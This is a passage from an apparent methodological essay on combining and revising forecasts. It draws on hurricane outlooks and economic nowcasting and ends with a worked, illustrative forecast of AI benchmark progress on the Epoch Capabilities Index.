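Panels include more people than a single modelling team, but their members can still rely on mostly the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and usually summarises their answers with the median. A median gives everyone the same say and limits the effect of extreme answers, but it can hide a deep split. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

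The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. If they had disagreed because they had different evidence, sharing it should have brought them closer together. The persistent gap suggests that they interpret the same evidence through different models, which favours a mixture of their forecasts over extremizing.

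One of the tournament's questions, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has since been answered. In 2022, the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both dates were too late, so no weighted average of them could have been right. The experts were closer, but one question is too little evidence to weight them above superforecasters on other AI questions. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for weighting the two kinds of expertise in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level.

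Surveys can also give very different dates because their questions differ. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Mixing the two distributions would treat the 69-year gap as uncertainty about a single event. Some of the gap reflects a real difference between developing a capability and using it throughout the economy, but some comes from the wording, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job.

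### What the RAND review recommends

In a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers against averaging AGI forecasts as if they were independent data points. They sort forecasters by their underlying models of progress. Some expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI will take new methods and expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2050s, or later. A third group doubts that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. Sarma and colleagues advise testing plans against each of these views instead of choosing one.

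This is good advice for someone choosing a policy that has to work in every case. But someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for an early arrival also needs probabilities, which the review doesn't assign. A mixture can supply them while keeping the different views separate.

The review gives more weight to agreement between methods. It says that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that the signal is stronger because these methods are independent. They are probably not very independent. The review itself reports that prediction markets often move after major model releases, and survey respondents see those releases too. It also treats company investment as an implicit forecast, but acknowledges that the biggest investors often make the boldest claims about timelines. One impressive model could therefore move all these indicators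 at once.

Forecasters can't score these weights against the arrival of AGI until it happens, but they can score them against earlier milestones. *Combining Forecasts*, a paper published by the UK government, describes a similar approach that combines predictive distributions in an equal mixture for now, with a plan to weight them by past performance once there are enough forecasts to compare with outcomes. AI modellers could publish probabilities for several time horizons and benchmark scores over the next year. If one forecasting model gave the actual result a 40% chance and another gave it 10%, equal weights would become 80% and 20%. However, several milestones reached because of the same new AI model should count as little more than one result.

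## Revising a published forecast

Forecasters should revise a published forecast only when new information differs from what they expected. Seasonal hurricane forecasters publish several outlooks for the same season, and AI forecasters revisit their forecasts for the same milestones every few months. These revisions can show how well forecasters use evidence, sometimes years before anyone can score the forecasts.

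### Surprise and weight

Economists have worked out the arithmetic of revision for nowcasting, which means estimating current economic growth before the official figure comes out. Their estimates change as data on jobs, sales and factory output arrive. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern*, derived the link between each release and the revision that follows it. For a single release,

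revision = weight × (observed value − expected value).

A new data release changes a forecast by the surprise, which is the published figure minus the predicted one, multiplied by a weight. In an example from Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, US employers added 215,000 jobs in March 2016 and the bank's model had predicted 184,600, so the surprise was 30,400 jobs. The weight was about 0.0001 percentage points of GDP growth per thousand jobs, so the estimate of growth rose by 0.003 points. At that weight, a surprise of about a million jobs would move the estimate by 0.1 points.

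The weight depends on how closely surprises in the indicator have gone together with errors in the forecast:

weight = r × (standard deviation of forecast errors) / (standard deviation of surprises),

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a hurricane forecast typically misses by 40 units of accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), Pacific temperatures typically differ from expectations by 0.5°C, and r is −0.5. The weight is then −40 units per degree, so a Pacific half a degree warmer than expected lowers the forecast by 20 units. The earlier formula for updating a base rate is a special case, with the latest forecast taking the place of the base rate.

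When new data match a forecast, the central estimate should stay the same, however dramatic the data look. This matters for AI because so many new models set records. If a forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months, and a new model has twice the horizon of the best model from seven months earlier, the forecaster has no reason to change the predicted dates but may have reason to narrow the range around them.

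When two indicators are related, the first result changes what the forecaster should expect from the second. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to have a 10-hour time horizon. The model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes out first and suggests 16 hours. If METR then measures 16 hours, the measurement is no surprise. A forecaster who compared both results with the original expectations would count much of the improvement twice.

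### Why good revisions are unpredictable

If a forecaster already knows that next month's forecast will probably be lower, this month's forecast is too high. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available to the forecaster at the time. Neither the revisions to an efficient forecast nor its final error should be correlated with earlier revisions. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even though the tests may not have been independent.

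Under-reaction produces a positive correlation between successive revisions. Suppose new evidence justifies cutting a forecast from 90 to 50, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap with each revision. The published figures go from 90 to 70, then 60, then 55. Anyone who noticed the habit could predict the later cuts, and could have reached the correct figure of 50 at the start by doubling the first cut.

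Economists also test for this with a regression:

final error = a + b × revision,

where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. For the forecaster who closes half the gap, b is 1, because each revision leaves an equal distance still to go. For one who closes only a third, b is 2. A negative b suggests over-reaction. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, notes that the usual interpretation of this test, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed in 2015, assumes that people's forecasting strategies don't change over time.

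Frequent forecasts give the test more data. In *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, Chang and Levinson (2020) used roughly weekly forecasts by Federal Reserve staff, instead of only the eight a year that the staff produce for the bank's policy meetings. Chang and Levinson chose their regressions in advance, which kept them from searching for a striking result. They found that errors in the staff's GDP forecasts were correlated with revisions, so even well-resourced professionals with good data can fail the test.

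Forecasters may revise slowly partly because large changes are embarrassing. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus from 1978 to 1982. The forecasters incorporated new information slowly, which is consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes. There were also possible signs of herding towards the consensus.

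An average of many people's forecasts can move slowly even if nobody under-reacts. Suppose half of a panel updates in January and the other half in February, and everyone who updates moves straight from 2035 to 2031. The average goes to 2033 and then to 2031. Its revisions are predictable because some of the forecasts in it were out of date, so a panel's average is a poor basis for testing whether its individual members under-react.

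### Two seasons at Colorado State

Colorado State's outlooks for the past two hurricane seasons look like under-reaction. The 2025 figures below come from Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers (2025), in *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, and the 2026 figures from WLRN. All are percentages of average ACE:

| Season | April | June | July | August | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 126% | 126% | 114% | 114% | 108% |
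| 2026 | 73% | 57% | 41% | 41% | 16% |

In both 2025 and 2026, the team lowered its forecast and the season ended below even the lowered forecast. This could easily be chance. If every move were equally likely to go up or down, the single cut and the final miss in 2025 would be in the same direction half the time, and the two cuts and the final miss in 2026 would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. Both would happen about one time in eight.

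The reasons for each revision are better evidence. In June 2026, Klotzbach and colleagues lowered their ACE forecast from 90 units to 70 because they had become more confident of a moderate to strong El Niño. The April forecast already accounted for El Niño, but the team couldn't have known then whether its chance would rise or fall. Suppose that in April they gave a strong El Niño a 50% chance, and expected 60 units with one and 120 without, for an average of 90. If the chance then rose to five in six, the forecast would fall to 70. This invented example shows that a large cut can be efficient. If El Niño had faded instead, the forecast should have risen.

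Leaving the forecast unchanged in August is also easier to defend than it looks. According to WLRN's *Forecasters expect least active Atlantic hurricane season in more than a decade* (2026), the Atlantic had produced only 2.6 units by early August, more than 70% below average for the date. The average for the date is about 9 units, so a season at the forecast 41% of normal would have produced about 3.7. The shortfall against the forecast was therefore about 1 unit. Cutting the forecast from 50 units to the eventual 20 would have meant giving that one missing unit a weight of 30.

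The strength of El Niño is a better candidate for a missed surprise. FOX Weather's *NOAA releases updated 2026 Atlantic hurricane outlook as looming 'Super' El Niño* (2026) reports that the key region of the Pacific was already 2.07°C above average in early August, warmer than at the same point in 1982, 1991, 1997 or 2015. The July cut may already have allowed for some of this warmth. Forecasters have good reason to publish the Pacific temperature they expect, because without it nobody can tell how much of the warmth was still news to the team in August.

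One season can't show whether a team under-reacts, because a single error about El Niño could have made all four forecasts too high. Klotzbach and his co-authors say that judging their success takes a decade or more of real-time forecasts, along with long hindcasts. A test of revisions needs at least as much data. Four outlooks a year give two pairs of successive revisions, so ten seasons give only 20 pairs, and a correlation as high as 0.44 could arise by chance. If the Colorado State team had issued four outlooks in each of its 43 seasons, that limit would fall to about 0.21.

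The test of a forecast's revisions is whether someone could have predicted the direction of the next change. FOX 13's *2026 Atlantic hurricane season* (2026) quotes Colorado State as saying that its April forecasts have historically been less accurate than its later ones. That improvement doesn't show whether the revisions were predictable, because a forecaster who closes only half the gap to the outcome each time also becomes more accurate with every update.

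### NOAA's updates in 2023 and 2026

NOAA's August updates show that revisions can raise or lower a forecast in El Niño years. NOAA (2023) doubled the chance of an above-normal hurricane season from 30% in May to 60% in August and cut the chance of a near-normal season to 25%, because record Atlantic warmth seemed likely to counterbalance El Niño. The Atlantic had warmed far more than the agency expected in May.

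In 2026 the update favoured El Niño, and NOAA raised the chance of a below-normal season from 55% to 75%. That revision is equivalent to new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, compared with 3.5 for the 2023 revision. The agency reacted more strongly to the unexpectedly warm Atlantic in 2023 than to the strengthening El Niño in 2026.

Both updates moved towards what happened. A forecaster who ignored the Atlantic whenever El Niño was present would have got 2026 right and 2023 badly wrong, so the change of direction is mildly encouraging, though it doesn't test whether the updates were the right size.

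### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of whether someone updates their probabilities correctly. The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

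NOAA's figure for 2026, for example, rose from 55% to 75%, a movement of 0.20² = 0.04. Uncertainty fell from 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, a drop of 0.06. Movement was therefore two-thirds of the fall in uncertainty, which taken alone would be weak evidence of under-reaction.

But movement and the reduction in uncertainty should match only on average. NOAA's probability could have fallen in May instead, from 55% to 35%. That would have produced the same movement of 0.04 but reduced uncertainty by only 0.02. If that fall and the actual rise were equally likely, the average reduction in uncertainty would be 0.04, the same as the movement. Any rise from above 50% reduces uncertainty by more than its movement, so the shortfall in 2026 shows only that the probability went up.

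Including the outcome doesn't help much. The season was below normal, so the probability went from 75% to 100%, which adds 0.0625 and brings total movement to about 0.10, against a total fall in uncertainty of 0.2475. For 2023, the probability of an above-normal season went from 30% to 60% to 100%, a movement of 0.25 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.21, which hints at over-reaction instead. But the result also depends on the category. NOAA's probability of a below-normal season in 2023 went from 30% to 15% to zero, a movement of only 0.045 against the same fall of 0.21. A fair test needs many seasons, with the category chosen in advance.

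The test is most useful when a forecaster makes many updates. Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points. The movement is 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, but uncertainty fell by 0.25, ten times as much. Someone who updated correctly in five-point steps would sometimes move up and sometimes down, and would need an average of 100 steps to reach 0% or 100%. A lucky run of evidence could produce the ten-step path once, but a forecaster who regularly reaches the answer that way is incorporating information too slowly.

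### Small, frequent updates

Forecasters can revise in small steps and still be accurate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their probabilities. Less skilled ones tended to repeat their original answer or make rare, large changes.

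Frequent small revisions are consistent with Nordhaus's findings. Most days bring only minor news, so someone who follows events closely will often be slightly surprised, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. The economic forecasters erred by spreading their response to one large piece of news over several revisions. The two habits can look alike in a short record, but spreading out a response makes the next revision predictable.

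It is also unclear how much small updates themselves improve accuracy. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, and someone who starts close to the right answer has less need to move. A poor forecaster told to make only small changes could take months to correct a bad first guess. Advice to update often is safer, since people who did so also looked up more information and improved over time. Someone forecasting AI progress could reasonably check the evidence every month, make a small change or none in most months, and make a large one when a result is far outside expectations.

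### Dates that moved in opposite directions

In 2026, two prominent AI forecasts appeared to contradict each other. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its dates earlier, while the date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, moved later.

The two dates refer to different events. One of the AI Futures Project's main milestones is an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI. The Metaculus question asks for a single system that can pass a demanding kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of a US college entrance exam and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could automate coding before anyone tested it on the game. Better coding tools are strong evidence about the first date but only weak evidence about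 the second, so averaging the two revisions would make no sense.

The Metaculus date can also move later because of how the question resolves. Someone has to run the tests on one system and publish the results. If forecasters came to doubt that anyone would do this, the date would move later even if their view of AI hadn't changed.

Even with a clear definition, the median date forecast for an event tends to move later as long as the event hasn't happened. Suppose the event has a constant 20% chance of occurring each year. The median is always about 3.1 years away, so after a year without the event it has moved a year later. This revision is predictable but not a sign of error, because it was offset by the 20% chance that the event would happen during the year.

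A probability for a fixed deadline avoids this problem. In the same example, the chance of the event within three years starts at 49%. After one year without the event, it falls to 36%. If the event happens in the first year, it becomes 100%. The weighted average of the two results is 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 100% = 49%, the starting figure. A test of an AI forecaster's revisions should therefore use probabilities for fixed years, such as the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028, and include the milestones that have already happened.

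### New data and new methods

The AI Futures Project's revisions also combined new evidence with changes in method. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The project attributed most of that change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier. Much of the first change came from the model, but someone who saw only the dates might think that the evidence had pointed to slower progress and then reversed within a few months.

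Part of the 2026 revision came from a changed assumption, which can move a forecast without any new measurement of an AI system. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had thought an AI would need a three-year time horizon to automate coding, and he lowered that to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which moves the date about 11 months earlier if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about six months earlier if it doubles every four.

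Such a cut may still be justified. A forecaster who sees AI agents managing large software projects despite modest measured horizons might reasonably decide that the old requirement was too strict. But other people can't judge that reasoning from the date alone, and someone who never accepted the three-year requirement should ignore this part of the revision.

A forecaster can separate the two effects by running the old and new assumptions on both the old and new data. Suppose the best AI system has a ten-hour horizon, and new data change the estimated doubling time from six months to five. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the time left until the milestone is:

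| Required horizon | Doubling every 6 months (old data) | Doubling every 5 months (new data) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (old assumption) | 55 months | 46 months |
| 1 year (new assumption) | 46 months | 38 months |

The whole revision is about 17 months. If the forecaster changes the data first, the data account for 9.2 months and the assumption for 7.9. If the forecaster changes the assumption first, the data account for 7.6 months and the assumption for 9.5. The split depends on the order because a faster doubling time matters less when fewer doublings remain. A forecaster who publishes all four figures doesn't have to choose an order.

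Corrections to old data are a separate reason for a forecast to change. When METR re-estimated its time horizons, the figures for models that were already out changed, so a forecast could change without any new AI system. A forecaster can measure the effect by running the same method on the original and corrected figures.

### How to publish revisions

Forecasters should announce update dates in advance. Colorado State announced in April 2026 that it would update its forecast on 10 June, 8 July and 5 August. The New York Fed updates its nowcast every Friday at about 11:45 a.m. (New York Fed, 2023). A forecaster who chooses when to update can wait for news that supports a favoured view, or publish only when the change is large. Fixed dates also produce updates in which the forecast stays the same, which are necessary for any test of under-reaction.

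Some results are too important to leave until the next scheduled revision, so a forecast should state what would trigger an early one. The trigger should be a surprise large enough to matter even after the indicator is weighted for reliability. For example, a forecaster could publish the time horizon they expect the best model to have in six months, and promise an early update if a result would move the forecast's central date by more than half a year. Publishing the expected value also makes it harder to claim later that a result was no surprise.

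Forecasters should keep old versions public, next to the new ones and the outcome. Colorado State's summary of the 2025 hurricane season lists all four of its forecasts, with their 70% ranges, beside the observed figures. About 72% of the results fell within those ranges. The number of major hurricanes was within the range in some of the forecasts, but the number of hurricanes was outside it in all four. If a team overwrites its forecasts, nobody can calculate how much it revised them, and people may remember only the version that came closest.

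Each update should explain why the forecast changed. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) has a table with the expected value, actual value, weight and impact of every data release. Its growth estimate for the quarter fell from 2.08% on 26 April to 1.4% on 24 May, and a reader could trace that fall to particular releases. AI forecasters could publish a similar table for benchmark scores, time horizons and compute estimates, even if they set the weights by judgement.

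A change of method needs its own announcement. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, after extreme swings in the data during the pandemic made its model hard to estimate, and brought it back two years later with a new model. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) documents the new model. Colorado State's early forecasts relied heavily on rainfall in West Africa and a cycle of winds in the stratosphere, and the team replaced these predictors when they stopped working well. Its long record therefore covers several methods, and a test that pooled all 43 seasons could find under-reaction that the current method no longer has. Running the old method alongside the new one for a few updates shows how much of each revision comes from the switch.

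## A worked AI forecast with conflicting signals

AI forecasters can copy the procedure that seasonal hurricane forecasters use, but not their weights. The procedure is to estimate the effect of each cause, add the effects within each method, average across methods, publish a range, and revise it when something unexpected happens. It suits any target that someone will measure within a year or so, such as the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is the best score of any model so far.

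### Where the hurricane comparison fails

Colorado State has forecast 43 seasons and can test a new method on decades of older ones. The ECI has fewer than four years of good data. Epoch AI has extended it back to December 2021 but advises caution with scores from before 2023.

The AI record also has a trend, because new models keep the gains of earlier ones. The long-term average is a reasonable first guess for next year's hurricane activity, since each season starts from zero. For AI, only the pace of improvement can serve as a base rate, and that pace has changed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. With a single speed-up on record, forecasters can infer very little about how often speed-ups happen.

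The causes of AI progress are also less stable than those of Atlantic storms. El Niño suppresses the storms today the same way it did in 1982, but reasoning models, which have set every ECI record since September 2024, did not exist in 2023. A hindcast for 2023 therefore tests a forecasting method on a different kind of progress.

Finally, AI developers, unlike storms, can respond to forecasts. A company that expects a chip shortage may order early and prevent the slowdown that forecasters predicted. Developers can also train for the index's benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

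### The target and the base rate

The forecast target is the rise in the best ECI score over twelve months, with the starting and ending scores taken from the same edition of the index. The best score in late November 2026 was 173, according to Epoch AI's model comparison page *GPT-5.2*.

The forecast below covers only benchmark performance, because a higher ECI score doesn't guarantee better work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

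Several estimates of the base rate are close to 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Epoch AI later put the pace since September 2024 at 14. The table behind that later figure also shows how uneven progress has been:

| Half-year | Best score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 126.2 | 0.0 |
| January–June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
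| July–December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| January–June 2025 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| July–December 2025 | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

Progress was faster in the most recent year. Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in late November 2025, scores 153 in the newest edition, so the frontier gained 20 points in the following twelve months.

One fast year should raise the base rate only a little. The interval of 13 to 18 implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If a single year's gain typically differs from the underlying pace by 2.8 points, the fast year's weight is 1.5² / (1.5² + 2.8²), or about 0.22. The estimate then rises from 15.5 to about 16.5. The example uses the rounder figure of 15, and the sensitivity checks below use several others.

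### Three cases

This illustrative forecast assumes that growth in training compute has slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the rate in log terms. It also assumes that the ECI is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, as in the equation Ho and colleagues used.

On the old trend, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, which is 2.48 in natural logarithms. A base rate of 15 points therefore means 15 / 2.48, or about 6.04 points per log unit. The three cases from the earlier analysis of a compute slowdown give:

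| Algorithmic progress | Log growth of effective compute | ECI gain in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up enough to compensate | 2.48 | 15.0 |
| Is unaffected | 1.79 | 10.8 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.24 | 7.5 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the horizon would grow eightfold in the first case, about 4.5-fold in the second and less than threefold in the third.

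The three cases are rival accounts of how algorithms respond to a slowdown, so their weights are probabilities. With equal weights, the central forecast is

(15 + 10.8 + 7.5) / 3 = 11.1 points.

The range has to account for both the disagreement between the cases and the unevenness of progress within each one. The cases lie 3.9 points above, 0.3 below and 3.6 below the central forecast, so the variance between them, the average of the squared distances, is 9.4. If each half-year's gain has a standard deviation of 2 points around its expected value, and the errors in the two halves are independent, the variance within each case is 2² + 2² = 8. The mixture's total variance is therefore 17.4, and its standard deviation is about 4.2 points.

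If the scatter within each case follows a bell curve, the 80% range runs from about 6 to 17 points. Starting from 173, the best score a year later would be about 184, with an 80% range of 179 to 190.

The third case assumes algorithmic progress has already adjusted to the slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment happens within months. If the slowdown began on the first day of the forecast, and doubling the number of experiments doubled the improvement they produced, the third case would give 9.4 points in the first year and the average would be 11.7.

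### How far the answer moves

Changing the weights moves the forecast by less than the width of its range:

| Weights (15 / 10.8 / 7.5) | Central forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slowest case to the fastest adds 0.75 points, or about 18 days of progress at the old pace, so two forecasters whose weights differ by that much have little reason to argue about it.

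The base rate matters at least as much. With equal weights, the forecast is always 74% of the base rate, so a base rate of 13 points gives 9.6, 16.5 gives 12.2, and 18 gives 13.3. If the latest year's 20 points were the right base rate, the forecast would be 14.8, almost the same as the old trend without any slowdown.

The assumption that compute growth will slow is another large source of uncertainty. A forecaster who gives the slowdown only a 50% chance, and otherwise expects 15 points, would forecast 0.5 × 11.1 + 0.5 × 15, or about 13 points. Better evidence about whether companies are slowing their purchases of compute could therefore improve the forecast more than a long debate about the three weights.

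### The update after six months

Suppose the best score has risen by 7 points after six months. The equal-weight forecast implied 5.55, so the surprise is 1.45 points. The forecaster compares the gain with what each case predicted, using an error of 2 points. For errors that follow a bell curve,

relative likelihood = exp(−½ × (miss / 2)²).

Each starting weight is one third, so the new weights are the likelihoods divided by their sum, which is 1.96:

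| Case | Expected gain at six months | Miss | Relative likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 10.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 7.5 | 3.75 | +3.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With unrounded weights, the expected annual rate is now

0.494 × 15 + 0.370 × 10.8 + 0.136 × 7.5 = 12.4 points.

Half of that, 6.2 points, should come in the remaining six months. The full-year forecast is therefore 7 + 6.2 = 13.2 points, up from 11.1. Of the 2.1-point increase, 1.45 comes from the first-half surprise and the rest from the faster pace expected in the second half. The standard deviation falls from 4.2 to about 2.4, mostly because half the year is over.

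The evidence favours the fastest case over the slowest by 3.6 to 1, but over the middle case by only 1.3 to 1. After six months the fastest and middle cases differ by 2.1 points, about the size of the error, so one result can't do much to distinguish them.

Adding the full 7 points assumes that the whole gain will last, which is reasonable if developers made more progress than expected. The forecaster should instead use the expected annual rate, 12.4, for the whole year if the miss came from measurement error that a later edition will correct, or if a company released a model a few weeks early and will take correspondingly longer to release the next one.

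### A noisier measure

An error of 2 points for the gain is probably too small. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 in Epoch AI's table, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for a single score. A gain is the difference between two scores, so if their errors were unrelated, its error would be 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. It would be 2 points only if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

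The interval for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is only half as wide. This is partly because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so uncertainty grows as scores move away from that point. There are also fewer tests left that are hard for the best models. The top scores are now 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Near 100%, models with widely different capabilities get almost the same score.

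The uneven timing of releases adds to the noise. In the four half-years from July 2024 to June 2026, the root-mean-square difference between the actual gains and the expected 7.5 points was 2.9 points. With an error of 3 points, the same 7-point gain gives weights of 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23 and an annual rate of 11.8. With an error of 4 points, the weights are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, and the rate is 11.5, barely above the original 11.1. If the extra error is all in the measurement, 11.5 is also the right full-year forecast. Adding the 7-point gain to half the annual rate would give 12.7, but that would treat a very noisy reading as exact.

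A quiet period can mislead forecasters just as badly. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. A forecaster who applied the 2-point update to the second half of 2023, when there was no gain, would have put 86% of the weight on the slowest case. The pace of progress nearly doubled a few months later.

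### A bias shared by the scores

Refitting the index can raise several of the newest scores together, an error that averaging more benchmarks can't remove. GPT-5.2 rose from 153.3 in Epoch AI's September table to 155 in late November. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the model of that name at 152, up from 150.0, and its *Claude Opus 4.6* lists that newer model at 156, up from 155.0. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153, so no single correction fits every model.

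Suppose a forecaster takes the starting score from an old edition and the latest score from a new one, and the refit has added 2 points to the latest score. The gain appears to be 7 points but is actually 5. Using 5 in the same calculation gives weights of 0.20, 0.43 and 0.36. The annual rate falls to 10.4 and the full-year forecast to 5 + 5.2 = 10.2. Mixing editions raised the forecast by 2.1 points when it should have fallen by 0.9.

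Often the size of the bias is unknown. If the uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the total error in the gain is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. The weights become 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, and the expected annual rate is 11.6. This is a much smaller update than the original, and twenty more similar benchmarks wouldn't justify a larger one.

The forecaster should wait to update if Epoch AI has refitted the index but the starting model has no score in the new edition, because nobody knows how much of the gain is real. The forecaster can republish the old forecast with an explanation, then update once both scores come from one edition. A sudden change in the mix of benchmarks is another reason to wait, because a model's score can vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on mathematics and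 164 on software. At 15 points a year, that six-point difference equals almost five months of progress.

### Subjective weights

Critics can fairly object that the weights depend on judgement. Equal weights do too, because the forecaster decides how to divide up the possibilities. For example, splitting the slowest case into two versions with the same prediction, then weighting all four cases equally, would lower the forecast from 11.1 to 10.2 without any new evidence.

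The weights still do less damage when they are stated than when they are hidden in a single number, because a reader who sees all three cases can replace the weights and recalculate the forecast in a minute. New results also reduce the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose an optimist starts with 60% on the fastest case and 20% on each of the others, and a pessimist starts with 60% on the slowest and 20% on each of the others. Their forecasts are 12.7 and 9.7 points. After the 7-point gain in the first half of the year, the optimist forecasts 13.9 and the pessimist 12.7, so the gap shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.2. Much of that convergence occurs simply because half the year is over, but the evidence also moves the pessimist's weights towards the faster cases.

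There is some reason to depart from equal weights. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which makes it less likely that algorithmic progress would slow fully in proportion to compute. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% would reflect that and give 11.8 points. Because the evidence comes from one company, a much larger departure from equal weights would be hard to defend.

### A reserve for "none of these"

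All three cases could be wrong, because AI research assistants could push progress above the old trend, the index could run out of useful benchmarks, or developers could discover another method as important as reasoning. The three-case mixture gives only a 1.3% chance of a gain above 20 points, although the frontier has just gained about 20 points in a year.

A forecaster can allow for this by reserving some weight for "none of these", such as 10%, with 30% on each of the three cases. The reserve needs its own distribution to affect the forecast. A wide one, with a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of 10, reflects ignorance about what the missing model would predict. Adding it barely changes the central forecast, from 11.1 to 11.5 points, but raises the standard deviation from 4.2 to 5.2. The chance of a gain above 20 points more than triples, to 4.3%.

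The reserve can gain or lose weight like any other case. Its forecast gain for a half-year has a mean of 7.5 points and a standard deviation of 5. The calculation must now use full probability densities, because the reserve has a wider distribution than the other cases. A gain of 7 points is ordinary under the named cases, so it reduces the reserve from 10% to about 6%. A gain of 12.7 points, as in late 2024, would raise the reserve to 69%. At that point the forecaster should stop adjusting the three old weights and look for a new explanation.

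The 10% is a judgement, and surprises in past forecasts are the best guide to its size. The ECI record contains one obvious surprise in less than four years. On that record, 10% is closer to a minimum than to a cautious overestimate.

### A single trend line

A forecaster could instead just extend the trend, which gives 15 points. Simple methods often do well, as the research on combining forecasts showed, and the trend line has done well recently. A line rising by 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 169.5 in late November 2026, 3.5 points below the actual figure.

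It did much worse at the previous turning point. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A forecaster who instead used the 8 points a year Epoch AI gives for the period before April 2024 would have missed by 12 points, because the frontier rose from 130 to 150. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, but a forecaster that September would have had only a few months of data in which to detect it.

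The mixture already includes the trend line, at a third of the weight, as the case in which algorithms make up for slower growth in compute. When compute is growing at its usual pace, a trend line with a realistic uncertainty range is hard to improve on. But if compute growth halves, giving the trend line all the weight means assuming that one of the main causes of past progress no longer matters.

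One more year of data is unlikely to settle the choice between the trend line and the equal mixture, because they differ by 3.9 points and the assumed scatter in a year's gain is 2.8 points.

### A backtest on 2023–2026

A backtest would apply each method to past dates and compare its forecasts with what happened. Starting a twelve-month forecast every quarter from January 2023 to October 2025 would give twelve forecasts, but they would overlap heavily and together cover less than four years.

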